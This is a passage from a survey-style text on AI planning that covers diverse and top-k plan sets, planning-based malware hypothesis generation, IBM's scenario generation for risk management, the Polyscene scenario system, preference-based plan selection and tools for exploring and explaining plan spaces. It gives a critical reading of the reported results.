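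Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Cities to Games*, tried behaviour planning on three less conventional problems. For a story about Aladdin, they set the goal as any marriage and gave each combination of marriages its own cell. In one of the resulting stories, the dragon falls in love with Aladdin and gives up the lamp, which Aladdin uses to marry Jasmine. In two others, the genie decides whom the dragon marries. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't make the characters' behaviour believable. For the first level of *Super Mario Land*, they looked for ways to win that differ in whether Mario kills an enemy or avoids it.

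They also produced alternative land-use plans for the town of St Andrews, using scores for sustainability and land-use diversity as the axes. This example relied on a simple simulator with invented rules for converting land, and Abdelwahed and colleagues say a realistic version would need rules from an urban planning expert. The examples show that users can define very different kinds of feature, but they don't show whether an author or a town planner would find the resulting sets useful.

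### What a higher cost bound adds

In the logistics task, the optimal plans for truck 2 and truck 3 are 0.4 apart. Raising the cost bound from 20 to 21 adds two plans that put one package on each truck. This gives the dispatcher four plans, but the smallest distance between any two falls to 0.22. No fifth plan is at least 0.15 from each of the other four, so a request for five plans at least that far apart has no solution.

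At a bound of 22, the request has a solution, but the extra plan may be worthless. The planner can return one version of truck 2's plan with an empty round trip by truck 3 and another with an empty round trip by the aeroplane. These are 4/24, or 0.17, apart, which is enough to count as different. A bound that allows more useful plans also allows more padded plans, and requiring a minimum distance doesn't filter out the padded ones. Removing plans with needless actions before the selection would help. In this example, the subset rule would leave out both padded versions.

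The right cost bound therefore depends on which differences the user cares about, but in most diverse planners the developers decide what counts as a difference. LPG-d and the planners of Vadlamudi and Kambhampati use a built-in distance based on shared actions. The generate-then-select planners let the user choose among several distances, but it is hard to tell from a distance's formula which plans will be selected.

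Behaviour planning makes the choice of differences more visible. Abdelwahed and colleagues split it among three people. The end user may describe which differences matter, a domain expert turns these into features, and a planning expert writes the formulas. If the end user gives no description, the domain expert decides alone. In the case studies on stories, cities and games, the researchers acted as the domain experts.

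These choices determine which plans the end user can see. The sustainability score for St Andrews is the share of land given to green space, commerce and public facilities, so replacing homes with shops raises it. A planner may therefore fill the high-sustainability cells with plans that remove housing. Cell width also matters. In one of the rover examples, each cell covers five units of energy, so a plan that leaves a rover with 11 units can share a cell with one that leaves it 14, and the user sees only one of them.

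The dispatcher in the logistics task could miss the main choice, which truck to use, in this way. The resource feature in the experiments counts how many of the listed vehicles a plan uses but doesn't record which ones. If the axes are this count for the second city's trucks and the order of deliveries, the plan with truck 2 and the plan with truck 3 fall into the same cell whenever the packages arrive in the same order. The planner then returns whichever plan the solver finds first and forbids the other. To be sure of seeing both, the dispatcher would have to know beforehand that the choice of truck mattered and ask for an axis that shows it.

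## Plan sets as explanations, hypotheses and scenarios

A plan can describe something to carry out, something that has already happened, or something that might happen. A dispatcher who asks for five plans will choose one to carry out, but nobody can choose which explanation or future is the real one. A network administrator who sees strange traffic therefore wants a list of possible causes that includes the true one, and a company preparing for the long term wants a list of futures that includes something like the one it will face.

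### Explaining an observation, or paying to ignore it

*Hypothesis Exploration for Malware Detection using Planning* (Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, 2013) describes how to turn a series of observations into a planning task. An expert first describes how malware behaves. The malware infects a computer, contacts its controller, spreads to neighbouring machines and then does damage, for example by clicking on adverts to earn money. The expert also describes harmless behaviour, such as that of a web crawler, a program that visits pages automatically. Each stage can produce certain observations, and some observations fit several stages. The actions in the planning task move the computer from one stage to another.

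Network records carry times, so the planner must process the observations one by one in a fixed order. It can explain an observation if the computer is in a stage that could have produced it. It can also discard any observation, but at a high cost. The goal is to explain or discard every observation. Without the discard action, a single observation that could not be explained would leave the task with no plan.

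Each plan is then a possible account of what happened on the computer. Malicious stages cost more than harmless ones, and each discarded observation adds to the plan's cost, so a low-cost plan is a plausible account.

Suppose a computer downloads a file from a blacklisted domain. Its traffic on IRC, a chat system that malware can use to reach its controller, then rises, and so does its traffic with advertising servers. Let each harmless stage cost 1, each malicious stage 3 and each discard 10, and let explaining an observation cost nothing. The four cheapest kinds of story are:

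| Story | Discarded observation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Malware arrives, contacts its controller over IRC and clicks on adverts | none | 9 |
| A crawler visits the blacklisted domain and some pages with adverts | IRC traffic | 11 |
| Malware arrives and contacts its controller over IRC, but does nothing more | advertising traffic | 16 |
| Malware arrives, contacts its controller by an unobserved route and clicks on adverts | IRC traffic | 19 |

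In fact, the computer is running a crawler while an employee chats on IRC. The IRC traffic is real but unrelated to the crawler, so it is unreliable evidence. The lowest-cost story is therefore false, and the second is true. An administrator who saw only the first might disconnect a healthy machine, and Sohrabi and colleagues warn that in critical infrastructure such an overreaction can be as bad as an infection. A request for k = 2 plans returns the true story. A cost bound of 1.2 times the optimal cost excludes it, because its cost is above the resulting limit of 10.8.

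The order of the first two stories depends on the cost assigned to a discard. If it were below 8, the crawler would come first. Sohrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find the right costs. They require only that discards have a high cost and that malicious actions have a higher cost than harmless ones.

### Looking for the true story in simulated traffic

In 2013, Sohrabi and colleagues knew of no planner that could return a set of near-optimal plans. They repeatedly ran LAMA, a satisficing planner, each time forbidding some actions from earlier plans. This produces many low-cost plans but doesn't guarantee that they are the k with the lowest cost.

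To test the method, they simulated computers that moved at random through the stages of a lifecycle and produced between 5 and 120 observations. Some observations were ambiguous, and a few were wrong or missing. One lifecycle was written by hand and had 18 stages, while a program generated the others. Each task had a limit of 300 seconds, and the planner succeeded if the true story was anywhere in its list. There were 80 tasks of each type:

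| Lifecycle | True story found in the first run of LAMA | Found in a later run | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 56 | 4 | 20 |
| Random, 10 stages | 18 | 12 | 50 |
| Random, 50 stages | 8 | 5 | 67 |
| Random, 100 stages | 3 | 3 | 74 |

The later runs raised successes from 85 to 109 out of 320. This supports looking beyond the first answer, but on the hand-written lifecycle, which is closest to real use, they added only four successes. A single run of LAMA can also return several plans, so the figures don't show how often the lowest-cost plan was the true one. Many of the failures were on tasks so large that LAMA returned few or no plans before time ran out.

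The measure of success was also generous because it counted the true story as found wherever it appeared in the list. With the hand-written lifecycle and 20 observations, the average list contained 117 plans, and nobody tested whether an administrator could pick out the true one. The planner also had the same lifecycle that generated the data, whereas real malware may do things that the expert never described. Sohrabi and colleagues add that an attacker might hide the true story among plausible ones.

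The group later applied the approach to clinical observations in intensive care and built tools for other people to use. *Interactive Planning-based Hypothesis Generation with LTS++* (Sohrabi, Udrea and colleagues, 2016) presents a development environment for such applications.

### Grouping the stories

A list of the k lowest-cost plans contains many that differ in only one or two details. *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation* (Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, 2016) introduced TK\*, a planner that finds the k lowest-cost plans with the K\* algorithm, groups similar ones into clusters and presents one representative of each cluster. On the paper's hypothesis-generation tasks, TK\* found up to 1,000 plans in no more time than two optimal planners took to find one.

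TK\* groups plans whose similarity is above a threshold. The fastest of its three clustering methods compares each new plan only with existing clusters' representatives. One of the similarity measures can also use expert knowledge about which actions resemble each other, so two ways of contacting a controller could count as nearly the same. Grouping plans by their cost or final state was quick but gave the least diverse representatives.

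The researchers compared TK\* with LPG-d and with the planner by Roberts and colleagues. The table shows two of their three groups of tasks, with averages over five tasks each:

| Tasks | Planner | Seconds | Plan cost | Distance on shared actions | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | TK\* with clustering | 1 | 1,502 | 0.51 | 1 |
| | LPG-d | 1 | 3,513 | 0.80 | 1 |
| | Roberts and colleagues | 1 | 1,789 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
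| Group 3 | TK\* with clustering | 3 | 1,492 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| | LPG-d | 384 | 16,520 | 0.87 | 1 |
| | Roberts and colleagues | 1 | 7,262 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

In these tasks a high cost means an implausible story. LPG-d's plans in group 3 cost 11 times as much as those from TK\*, so its variety came from implausible stories. Sohrabi and colleagues describe the diversity of their sets as somewhat lower than LPG-d's. That is fair for group 1, but in group 3 the gap is large, with a distance of 0.20 for their sets and 0.87 for LPG-d's. The gap may matter less than it seems, because two long stories can share most of their actions and still differ on whether the computer is infected.

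### Working out what someone is trying to do

Plan recognition applies the same encoding to an agent that has one of several possible goals. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) summarises two ways to estimate which goal the agent is pursuing. For each goal, the first compares the cost of plans that fit the observations with the cost of plans that don't. The second generates many plans, gives each a probability based on its cost and the number of observations it discards, and adds up the probabilities for each goal.

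When the probabilities of each goal's plans are added up, the lowest-cost plan can lead to a goal that is not the most probable one. Suppose that plan leads to goal A and has a probability of 0.4, while three other plans lead to goal B and have a probability of 0.2 each. Goal B is then more probable, at 0.6. A set of plans is therefore useful even if nobody reads it. But if B's three plans are reorderings of each other, B may be ahead only because the task allows its actions in several orders.

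Plan sets can also help to test goal recognisers. In a common test, a planner produces a plan for a known goal, the tester deletes some of the actions, and the recogniser has to identify the goal from the rest. In a February 2026 paper, Abdelwahed and colleagues object that the standard datasets, which come from planners that use heuristic search, don't test different action sequences for the same goal. A recogniser can then score well because it suits the plans those planners tend to produce, though a real agent might reach the same goal in another way.

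In an example task about stacking lettered blocks, SymK produced five plans for one arrangement, and the researchers deleted half the actions from each. A recogniser that looks for landmarks identified the correct arrangement in only one of the five cases.

The new score is the proportion of the five versions that a recogniser solves, and the tester sets the minimum score for the goal to count as recognised. The table shows how raising this minimum affects precision and accuracy. Precision is the share of the recogniser's chosen goals that are correct. Accuracy also gives credit for every wrong goal the recogniser rejects, so a high accuracy is much easier to achieve.

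| Share of actions visible | Precision, no minimum score | Precision, all five versions required | Accuracy, no minimum score | Accuracy, all five versions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 13% | 95% | 76% |
| 50% | 91% | 54% | 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that even a leading recogniser suffers from planner bias. The fall in precision is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A recogniser with no bias that solved each version independently with a probability of 0.8 would solve all five only 33% of the time. The versions also differ in which actions the researchers happened to delete. When no actions were missing and only the plans differed, precision fell by just two points. The experiment did not include a test that deleted actions at random from a single plan five times, which would have separated the effect of the plan from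 that of the deletions.

The new dataset still has some bias, because all five plans come from one planner and a top-k planner can return five reorderings of the same actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest diverse planners as a next step.

### IBM's scenarios for risk managers

*An AI Planning Solution to Scenario Generation for Enterprise Risk Management* (Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues, 2018) extended the method from explaining past events to generating future scenarios. Its Scenario Planning Advisor, developed at IBM, collects news and social media posts and suggests risks that seem to be emerging. An analyst selects some of these as observations, and the planner looks for chains of cause and effect that explain them and continue to a consequence for the business.

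The chains come from diagrams drawn by experts. In one diagram, lower demand for a commodity lowers its price, which reduces the profits of local and multinational companies. The lower profits lead IBM to reconsider its own prices. The experts also rate each link's likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. A high combined rating gives the link a low cost, so the lowest-cost plans contain developments that the experts consider likely, damaging or both.

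An analyst may select unrelated risks, so the planner can again discard observations. If the cost of a discard is too high, the planner builds long, unlikely chains to avoid it, and if the cost is too low, it discards observations instead of explaining them. The developers set the cost at five times that of a medium link. In tests with 26 randomly chosen observations, the lowest-cost plan still discarded 17 on average. With 30 or more, the planner ran out of time.

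The advisor uses K\* to find many plans, then clusters them by the facts that become true at any point in each plan. Users see three to six clusters, each presented as a scenario with a text summary and a graph of its causes and effects. The summary includes early signs unique to that scenario, so that a company can watch for them. Sohrabi and colleagues tried several distance measures for the clustering and kept the one whose scenarios the experts judged best, but they give no figures for those judgements.

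Several IBM teams tried the advisor in a pilot. They found it easy to use and reported that about 80% of the scenarios identified something that affected their business directly or indirectly. Teams exposed to frequent political and economic change found it more useful than teams in stable areas did. They also considered the graphs essential, because these showed why a scenario had appeared.

We can learn little about the planner from the 80% figure. Every plan has to end in a consequence that the experts had already marked as relevant to the business, so most scenarios should pass. The teams had not done scenario planning before, so there was nothing to compare the results with, and the developers did not collect detailed feedback on individual scenarios.

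The tool may save a lot of work. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, a 2021 follow-up by Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, reports that the manual process involves dozens of experts and hundreds to thousands of person-hours. But one expert and an assistant, with advice from others, took three months to make the diagrams for the pilot, so some of that work moves from writing scenarios to building the model.

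### Polyscene: every outcome within five events

Another planning system, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026), does not rank scenarios. It is based on the view, common in scenario planning, that a scenario has to be possible but need not be likely. Polyscene starts from a known situation and looks for the different outcomes that a limited number of events could produce. It is given no observations to explain or goal to reach.

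An analyst lists the possible events, what each actor wants, and the features that distinguish one outcome from another, which scenario planners call drivers. Polyscene accepts a sequence of events only if it meets these conditions:

- Each action serves the actor's own aims, replies to an action against that actor, or sets up a later action that does one of these.
- The events are connected, so a war that nobody reacts to is not enough.
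- No two facts contradict each other, such as an embargo by a cartel that has already split up.
- Something that the organisation cares about has changed by the end.
- The drivers end differently from what the organisation expects.

In a small model of the 1973 oil crisis, the task's rules allow 14 sequences of up to three events, including the empty one. Only two meet all the conditions. In one, war breaks out, the importing country resupplies its ally and the oil cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. If several sequences lead to the same combination of driver values, Polyscene returns one of them, much as behaviour planning returns one plan for each cell of its grid.

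The main case study covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs of countries is at war, which allows 32,768 combinations. The model has 65 types of action, ranging from public statements to attacks. A script used a week of news reports and some background tables to set the relations between the countries as of 1 January 2021, when none of the pairs was at war. With a budget of five events, Polyscene returned eight scenarios:

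| Wars at the end of the scenario | Which of them broke out by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | both |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | none |
| Russia–United States | none |

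Three pairs of countries went to war in those five years, and each of these wars is the only war in one of the scenarios. The other five scenarios combine two of the actual wars, mix an actual war with an imaginary one, or contain only imaginary wars. The ten pairs that stay at peace in every scenario also stayed at peace in reality.

This result shows that the model was broad enough to include the three wars within a short list, but not that Polyscene can forecast wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. They published the model after the wars had broken out, so they could have known which countries would be interesting. The set also doesn't indicate how likely war was, because the last condition excludes the outcome in which all six countries stay at peace.

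A simple baseline would have done almost as well. Seven of the 15 pairs of countries were already rated hostile or tense in the starting data, and all three wars were among those seven. Polyscene reduced the seven to five. Picking five of the seven at random would have included all three wars 29% of the time.

The scenarios also match what happened less closely if each one counts as a complete outcome. Russia and Ukraine were still fighting when Iran exchanged strikes with Israel in 2024 and with the United States in 2025, so the combination in which only Iran and Israel are at war never occurred. Of the eight combinations, the only one that occurred was the Russia–Ukraine war alone. Scenarios that combine it with the wars that coincided with it need more events than the budget allowed. With seven events, the set grows to 11 scenarios, one of which includes both the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United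 States wars.

The stories also don't have to resemble what happened. In the scenario for Iran and the United States, Iran masses its forces and strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran responded with missiles against an American base. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, even though the starting data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine. Polyscene returns the first acceptable story it finds for each outcome, so a different run can produce a different story. An organisation may benefit from preparing for the outcome, but the particular steps in the story may not be the ones that occur.

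The second case study is about how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. It covers the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz, again from January 2021. The drivers are whether the route is closed, whether ships have diverted and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line.

For Suez, Polyscene returned a closure, a diversion, and both together. These are every combination of the first two drivers except the normal one, so the set was almost certain to include the March 2021 canal blockage and the Red Sea diversions that began in December 2023. Abdelwahed and colleagues exclude the blockage from their count because they used it to set their thresholds.

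The set missed the production stops, which were harder to reach. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because the diversions had delayed parts and materials. Before production stops in the model, the manufacturer must have a disruption and three late deliveries, and use up its stock in two steps, which already takes more than five events. The number of outcomes for Suez stayed at three even with a budget of seven.

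Some correct outcomes had the wrong causes. In the scenario for the Red Sea diversion, ships divert because the canal is blocked, whereas the real ships diverted because of attacks. For Panama, the set contains a diversion round South America but not the drought that caused the real one. The shipping company Maersk instead moved its cargo across Panama by rail, an option missing from the model. None of the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz occurred during the period.

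### Ranking scenarios or leaving them equal

Ranking makes the set of plans depend on what the experts expect. If the experts who draw up IBM's diagrams rate a war as unlikely, plans that include it cost more, and the planner may reach its limit of k plans before it finds them. The ratings for impact reduce this risk, since a damaging development can have a fairly low cost even if it is unlikely. Because these ratings also affect cost, a plan's cost is not a measure of its probability, although Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the advisor as ranking its plans by likelihood.

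Polyscene does not favour familiar futures in this way, but it still favours futures that need few events. With a limit of five events, no scenario includes a war between China and the United States, while a war between Iran and Ukraine appears twice. The number of events a future needs depends on how the analyst divides the world into events. A late delivery counts as one event however long it lasts, so the scenarios could have included the production stops if the model had a single "long delay" event.

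Polyscene also gives no guidance on which of its eight scenarios to prepare for first, so a company that can prepare for only two will have to rank them itself. The advisor gives some guidance, but it is only as good as the experts' ratings.

### When somebody has to act

A set of possible explanations has to meet different requirements from a set of plans to carry out. A dispatcher loses little if the list leaves out the best plan but includes one that is almost as good. If an administrator's list leaves out the true explanation, a similar explanation may still lead to the right response, but the next most plausible explanation may lead to the wrong one.

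The rules for leaving plans out need more care for the same reason. The subset rule removes a plan with a needless empty drive, which a dispatcher doesn't want to see. But people and programs do needless things. Malware might contact its controller twice when once would have been enough. A planner that uses the subset rule would leave out the plan that matches what happened, and an analyst comparing the plans with the records would find no exact match.

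Many applications need both kinds of set. *Knowledge Engineering for Planning-Based Hypothesis Generation* (Sohrabi, Udrea and Riabov, 2014) describes an intensive care application that generates hypotheses about a patient's condition, then refines them to create a recovery plan. The hypotheses need to include the patient's real condition, while the staff will carry out only one recovery plan.

The best action may not be the best response to any single hypothesis. The obvious response is to disconnect the computer if the malware hypothesis is true, and to do nothing if the crawler hypothesis is true. Blocking the computer's IRC traffic for an hour would cut the malware off from its controller in the first case and interrupt an employee's chat in the second. An administrator who saw only one of the hypotheses would have no reason to consider blocking the traffic.

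## Helping a person find the plan they want

A person who has a set of plans still has to pick one, and the set may contain anywhere from five plans to five billion. If the planner has a rough description of the person's preferences, it can select a short list to suit them. If the set is too large to read, the person needs a way to search it. Once two or three plans remain, the person may want to know why the planner ranks one above another.

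### When the planner doesn't know the trade-off

A traveller may care about both time and money without being able to say how much an hour is worth. Nguyen and colleagues represent this with a weight w between 0 and 1. The traveller's combined cost for a plan is

V = w × time + (1 − w) × money,

and the best plan is the one with the lowest combined cost. The planner doesn't know w, but it knows how likely each value is. If it has no information at all, it treats every value as equally likely.

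Nguyen and colleagues score a set of plans by its expected cost. For each value of w, they take the combined cost of the best plan in the set, then average these costs over all values of w. A low score means the set probably contains a good plan for this traveller, whatever their value of w. The measure comes from research on scheduling, where it is called Integrated Convex Preference.

Suppose there are three plans:

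| Plan | Time | Money | Combined cost | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w | above 0.625 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | between 0.375 and 0.625 |
| Cheap | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w | below 0.375 |

If the traveller is given only the middle plan, the expected cost is 5. If the traveller can choose from all three, the cheap and fast plans each cost 3.5 on average over the values of w where that plan is best. The expected cost is therefore 0.375 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.375 × 3.5 = 3.875.

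Offering just the fast and cheap plans gives most of this improvement, with an expected cost of 4. The middle plan is not in this best pair, even though it is the best single plan. Partial knowledge of the traveller's preferences can also shorten the list. If the traveller is known to care more about time than money, so that w is between 0.5 and 1, the cheap plan is never the best, and the other two plans do as well as all three.

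A larger example from Nguyen and colleagues shows which plans the measure leaves out:

| Plan | Time | Money | When it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | w above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | never |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | w between 0.67 and 0.77 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | never (plan 3 is faster and cheaper) |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | never |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | never (plan 5 is faster and cheaper) |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | w below 0.67 |

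No plan beats plan 2 or plan 5 on both time and money, so both belong to the Pareto set. But for every value of w, some other plan has a lower combined cost. Plans 1, 3 and 7 alone therefore give the lowest possible expected cost.

### Building the list

The simplest way to build such a set is to draw several values of w at random and look for the best plan for each. This can waste effort, because plan 7 is best for two thirds of the possible values and the planner will keep finding it. Ten random values have a 34% chance of missing plan 3, although in this example missing it would raise the expected cost only from 7.32 to 7.36.

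Another method repeatedly adds the plan that most reduces the set's expected cost. A poor first choice can spoil the result. In the three-plan example, the method starts with the middle plan, and adding either of the others gives an expected cost of 4.44. The fast and cheap plans together would have given 4. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a hybrid of the two methods that uses three random weights to find the first few plans, then adds plans that reduce the expected cost.

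They tested these methods on 60 competition tasks, allowing up to ten plans and ten minutes per task, and compared them with LPG-d, which looks for plans that share few actions. When every weight was equally likely, the random-weights method gave a lower expected cost than LPG-d on 56 tasks, and the hybrid did so on 57. The hybrid beat the random-weights method on 37 tasks and tied with it on six. On many of the larger tasks where the hybrid lost, it had spent most of the ten minutes finding the first three plans.

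LPG-d isn't designed to reduce expected cost, so it was likely to score worse on this measure. The result still matters to anyone who uses action distance as a substitute for knowing a person's preferences. If the person is known to care about time and money, the planner should offer plans that differ in those two things.

### What the expected cost assumes

The calculation assumes that the traveller chooses perfectly. A traveller who picked at random from the three plans would have an expected cost of 5.67, which is worse than being given only the middle plan. If the traveller does choose perfectly, adding a plan never makes a set worse, so the measure gives no reason to keep the list short.

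The measure also assumes that people weigh time and money in a fixed proportion. Someone who has to arrive within 10 hours would want plan 5, the cheapest plan that meets the deadline, but including it does not raise a set's score.

Treating every weight as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the result depends on the units. If the planner converts the times in the three-plan example from hours to minutes, the fast plan becomes best for 97% of the weights. A planner allowed to show only one plan would now show the fast one, even though the plans and the traveller haven't changed.

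A set of plans can have a lower expected cost than another and still contain the better plan less often, although Nguyen and colleagues state otherwise. For example, the three plans have an expected cost of 3.875, which is lower than that of a single plan that takes 3.9 hours and costs 3.9, but the single plan is better for 52.5% of the weights. The three plans have the lower expected cost because they are much better for travellers with strong preferences.

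### Questions about a set too large to read

If nobody knows what the person cares about, the planner can store every plan and let the person ask questions. Planalyst, the program that Speck and colleagues used for counting plans, starts by describing all plans up to a length limit with a logical formula, as behaviour planning does.

Planalyst then converts the formula into a form that makes counting easy. It can multiply the counts of parts joined by "and", because they have no variables in common, and add the counts of parts joined by "or", because they can never be true together. In the bus and taxi task, each of the two legs is by bus or taxi, which gives (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4 plans. To count the plans that start with a taxi, the program sets the count for a bus on the first leg to 0 and gets 1 × 2 = 2. The probability that a random plan starts with a taxi is therefore 2/4, or 1/2.

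The conversion can take a long time, but later questions about the plans and their actions are quick to answer. Questions can also combine conditions. For example, a person can ask what fraction of the plans in the bus and taxi task use at least one taxi, and the answer is 3/4.

The same structure lets Planalyst draw plans at random, with every plan equally likely, without listing them all. This could help the dispatcher in the logistics task. Half of the optimal plans use one truck and half use the other, so a random sample of five will include plans for both trucks 94% of the time. But if one option allows many more orderings than another, most of the sampled plans will use that option.

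In their counting experiment, Speck and colleagues compared Planalyst with K\* and SymK on 1,094 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each program completed, with the length limit as a multiple of the shortest known length:

| Length limit | K\* | SymK | Planalyst, counting only | Planalyst, listing every plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 351 | 309 | 335 | 253 |
| 1.1 | 289 | 231 | 300 | 182 |
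| 1.2 | 212 | 173 | 251 | 130 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 91 | 170 | 61 |

K\* was best at the tightest limit, but counting was best at every looser one, because K\* and SymK have to generate each plan. On one family of tasks, Planalyst counted up to 8.9 trillion plans, while K\* managed about 10 million.

More than half of Planalyst's 58-task lead over K\* at 1.5 comes from a single family of 30 tasks, called "movie", where Planalyst finished all 30 and K\* finished none. Planalyst also failed on some kinds of task that K\* could handle. For example, it completed none of the 16 chemical synthesis tasks because it couldn't write out all the possible actions, while K\* completed seven.

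### Narrowing the set one action at a time

Speck and colleagues look for facets because knowing that there are a billion plans doesn't help anyone choose one. A facet is an action that some plans within the limit use and others don't, so it is a choice that is still open. Finding facets is also easier in theory than counting plans, because deciding whether an action is a facet is only as hard as deciding whether any plan exists within the limit.

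They measure the significance of an action by how many facets disappear if the plan has to include it:

significance = (facets before − facets after) / facets before.

The optimal plans for the logistics task have only ten facets, the actions of trucks 2 and 3. If the dispatcher requires truck 2 to load a package, that truck must do the whole job and no facets remain. The significance of this decision is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. The 3,301,056 remaining plans are all reorderings of each other.

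*Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* (Gnad, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a tool called PlanPilot. The user requires or forbids one action at a time, and after each step the tool can show how many facets and plans remain. It records the steps, so the user can go back and make a different choice.

Their small example has three plans for handling aircraft parts. All of them begin by unloading a wing. One then unloads a flap. The other two load an aileron, followed by either a wing or a wing tip. The table shows what different first steps would do:

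| First step | Plans left | Facets left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Require unloading the flap | 1 | 0 |
| Require loading the aileron | 2 | 2 |
| Forbid loading the wing tip | 2 | 3 |

The last two steps both leave two plans, but forbidding the wing tip leaves two that differ more from each other. So the number of facets left reflects how varied the plans are, which the number of plans doesn't. PlanPilot can show how a step would change the facets before the user commits to it. Gnad and colleagues suggest choosing steps that remove many facets to reach a short list quickly, and steps that remove few to keep the list varied.

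A facet in PlanPilot can refer to an action at a particular step, such as loading a package at step 3, or to whether the action occurs anywhere in the plan. The dispatcher only needs the second kind to choose a truck. Someone who needs a certain package loaded first can use facets that specify the step, but has to deal with many more of them.

Gnad and colleagues designed the tool with an Airbus logistics problem in mind. Beluga cargo aeroplanes bring aircraft parts to a factory in a fixed order. The parts wait in racks, where workers can take out only the outermost item at either end. Engineers used to spend hours planning this by hand. Automated planners can now do it, but the engineers want to ask about alternatives and prepare for changes to the flight schedule.

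PlanPilot is harder to use if the person's preference isn't about a single action. A dispatcher who wants an even workload would have to work out which loads and drives to forbid. The list of facets can also include pointless choices. If the dispatcher raises the limit to 21 actions, an empty flight back to the second city becomes a facet, because a plan can now include it and still reach the goal.

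A language model can make such a tool more approachable. *LLMs for textual plan space explanation in PlanPilot* describes *PlanningCopilot*, which lets people explore the plans and facets through text. Participants in a user study reported a significantly better experience, though this doesn't show that they found better plans.

### Requests that leave out the right plan

Requiring or forbidding actions can only remove plans, so it can't recover a plan that the original limit or goal excluded, even if the person would like that plan best. For example, a traveller who asks for a journey costing at most 3 may be happy to pay 4 for taxis all the way after seeing that option, but a set with q = 3 doesn't contain it.

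*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) studies travel and shopping tasks in which an agent turns a user's request into a specification for a planner. The specification often excludes plans that the user would accept. Current agents try to improve it by asking about preferences, but they recover few of the missing plans. Good revisions first widen the set of allowed plans and then narrow it. The paper therefore recommends getting early feedback on concrete plans outside the user's request, then using later feedback to rule out plans the user would reject. Recognising which trade-offs a user would accept remains an open problem.

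The platform in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) also lets users change their minds. After setting some goals and inspecting sample plans, they can add goals or preferences that the samples brought to mind. They can enter a new goal through a template or describe it in their own words for a language model to translate. The actions and the initial state stay fixed, so a user who notices that a plan relies on a closed road cannot correct the task during planning.

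### Why one plan is better than another

People often question a plan by comparing it with an alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a study in which 15 people saw plans for three tasks and asked questions about them. Many of the questions took the form "Why A rather than B?" A planner can begin to answer by adding B as a requirement and solving the task again. Comparing the new plan with the original shows how much worse the alternative is, but doesn't explain why it is worse.

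To find the cause of a difference in plan quality, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (*Explaining Plan Quality Differences*) remove details from the task until the plans with and without the new requirement are equally good. They call each simplified version of the task an abstraction. Suppose a truck has to take a package from a depot to a butcher, and loading takes 1 minute. A small truck can cross a bridge, which takes 20 minutes, for a total of 21. A large truck is too heavy for the bridge, so it has to drive 10 minutes to the grocer's and another 15 to the butcher, for a total of 26.

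Two numbers describe how well an abstraction explains the difference:

- convergence = 1 − (difference between the two plans after the change) / (difference before);
- perturbation = (change in the cost of the original plan) / (its cost before).

A good explanation has a convergence of 1, because it accounts for the whole difference, and a perturbation of 0, because it leaves the original plan as good as it was. In this example, cost is time:

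| Detail removed | Small truck | Large truck | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight limit on the bridge | 21 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving time from depot to grocer | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Loading time | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.05 |

Removing the driving time also makes the trucks equal, but only by giving both a new, unrealistically fast route. The weight limit is the explanation a dispatcher would expect.

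The 2026 user study by Krarup and colleagues tested whether people explain such differences in a similar way. They recruited 20 adults online, with jobs ranging from carer to software engineer. Each participant read plain-language descriptions of four tasks involving deliveries, a satellite, construction and a planetary rover, then saw the best plan for each task and answered two questions about it. Each question added a requirement that made the plan worse or the task impossible, and the participant had to explain why.

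The researchers then identified the reason in each explanation, removed the matching detail from a formal version of the task, and solved the task again. For example, one participant explained that the rover could not complete its task by a certain path because the path never reached a place where the rover could send its data. Removing that requirement gives an abstraction in which the rover can send data from anywhere.

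*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abstractions in people's explanations accounted for the whole difference and didn't improve the original plan. In the delivery example, people would mention the weight limit and not the driving time. The earlier method searched through abstractions without favouring such explanations. The new method rules out unhelpful abstractions early and guides the search with three rules of thumb from the study.

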